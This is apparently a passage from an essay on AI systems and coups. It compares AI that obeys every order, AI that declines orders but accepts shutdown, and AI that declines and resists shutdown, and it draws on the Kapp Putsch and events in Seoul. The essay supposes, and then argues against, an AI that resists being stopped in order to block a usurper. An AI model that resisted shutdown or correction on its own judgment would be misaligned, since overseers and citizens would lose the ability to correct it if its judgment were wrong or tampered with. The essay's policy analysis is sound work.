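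At present, the developer also often writes the rules. The tests in Claude's constitution are whether people gain power by a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. These are reasonable, but voters did not choose them, and Anthropic can revise them. When Anthropic kept two limits on military uses of Claude, the defence secretary accused it of trying to seize a veto. For government systems, a legislature could list the forbidden acts and courts could interpret the list, while the developer builds and tests the refusals. This would offer little protection where the leader already controls the legislature and the courts.

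### Declining an order without resisting

An AI system could refuse an order yet never resist being stopped. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this position. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape shutdown, even if it thinks the people directing it are acting illegitimately. The human equivalent is an officer who openly refuses an order but hands over his command when told to.

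| Design | If it mistakes a lawful order for an unlawful one | If it correctly recognises an unlawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | It carries out the order | It carries out the order |
| Declines but accepts being stopped | People have to do the work another way | The usurper has to find someone else |
| Declines and resists being stopped | The government may be unable to replace it | It may block the usurper |

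A system that resists might protect a democracy better from a determined usurper. But if its judgment is wrong, or someone has tampered with it, citizens may have no way to correct it. The usurper can try again with other forces, but the citizens can try again too, as long as the system isn't holding power itself. Despite its serious weaknesses, the middle design therefore seems the best of the three while people can't verify a system's judgment.

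Declining to act can favor one side. In Berlin in 1920, Seeckt declined to send troops against the Kapp Putsch, and the elected ministers had to flee. A lawful government could be as helpless if its AI police systems wrongly declined to act against an armed gang at the parliament. That government would need people or other systems that could take over quickly.

A usurper could also exploit an AI system that accepts shutdown. If the system controlled the gates of a parliament, a president could order it shut down and then send in loyal guards. The system would at least not be helping him, but it could not protect the lawmakers, so any active defence would have to come from people.

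The most serious weakness is that a president might change the refusing system's rules or replace it with an obedient one. Governments could reduce this danger by letting one authorised official stop the system, but requiring a court or the legislature to approve changes to its list of forbidden acts or a restart with a replacement model. The president could then still shut down a dangerous system but could not quickly make it assist in wrongdoing.

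This arrangement would work only if the approvals took longer than the legislature needed to respond. In Seoul, lawmakers voted two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration. A president who could change the systems' rules within an hour could have done so before the vote.
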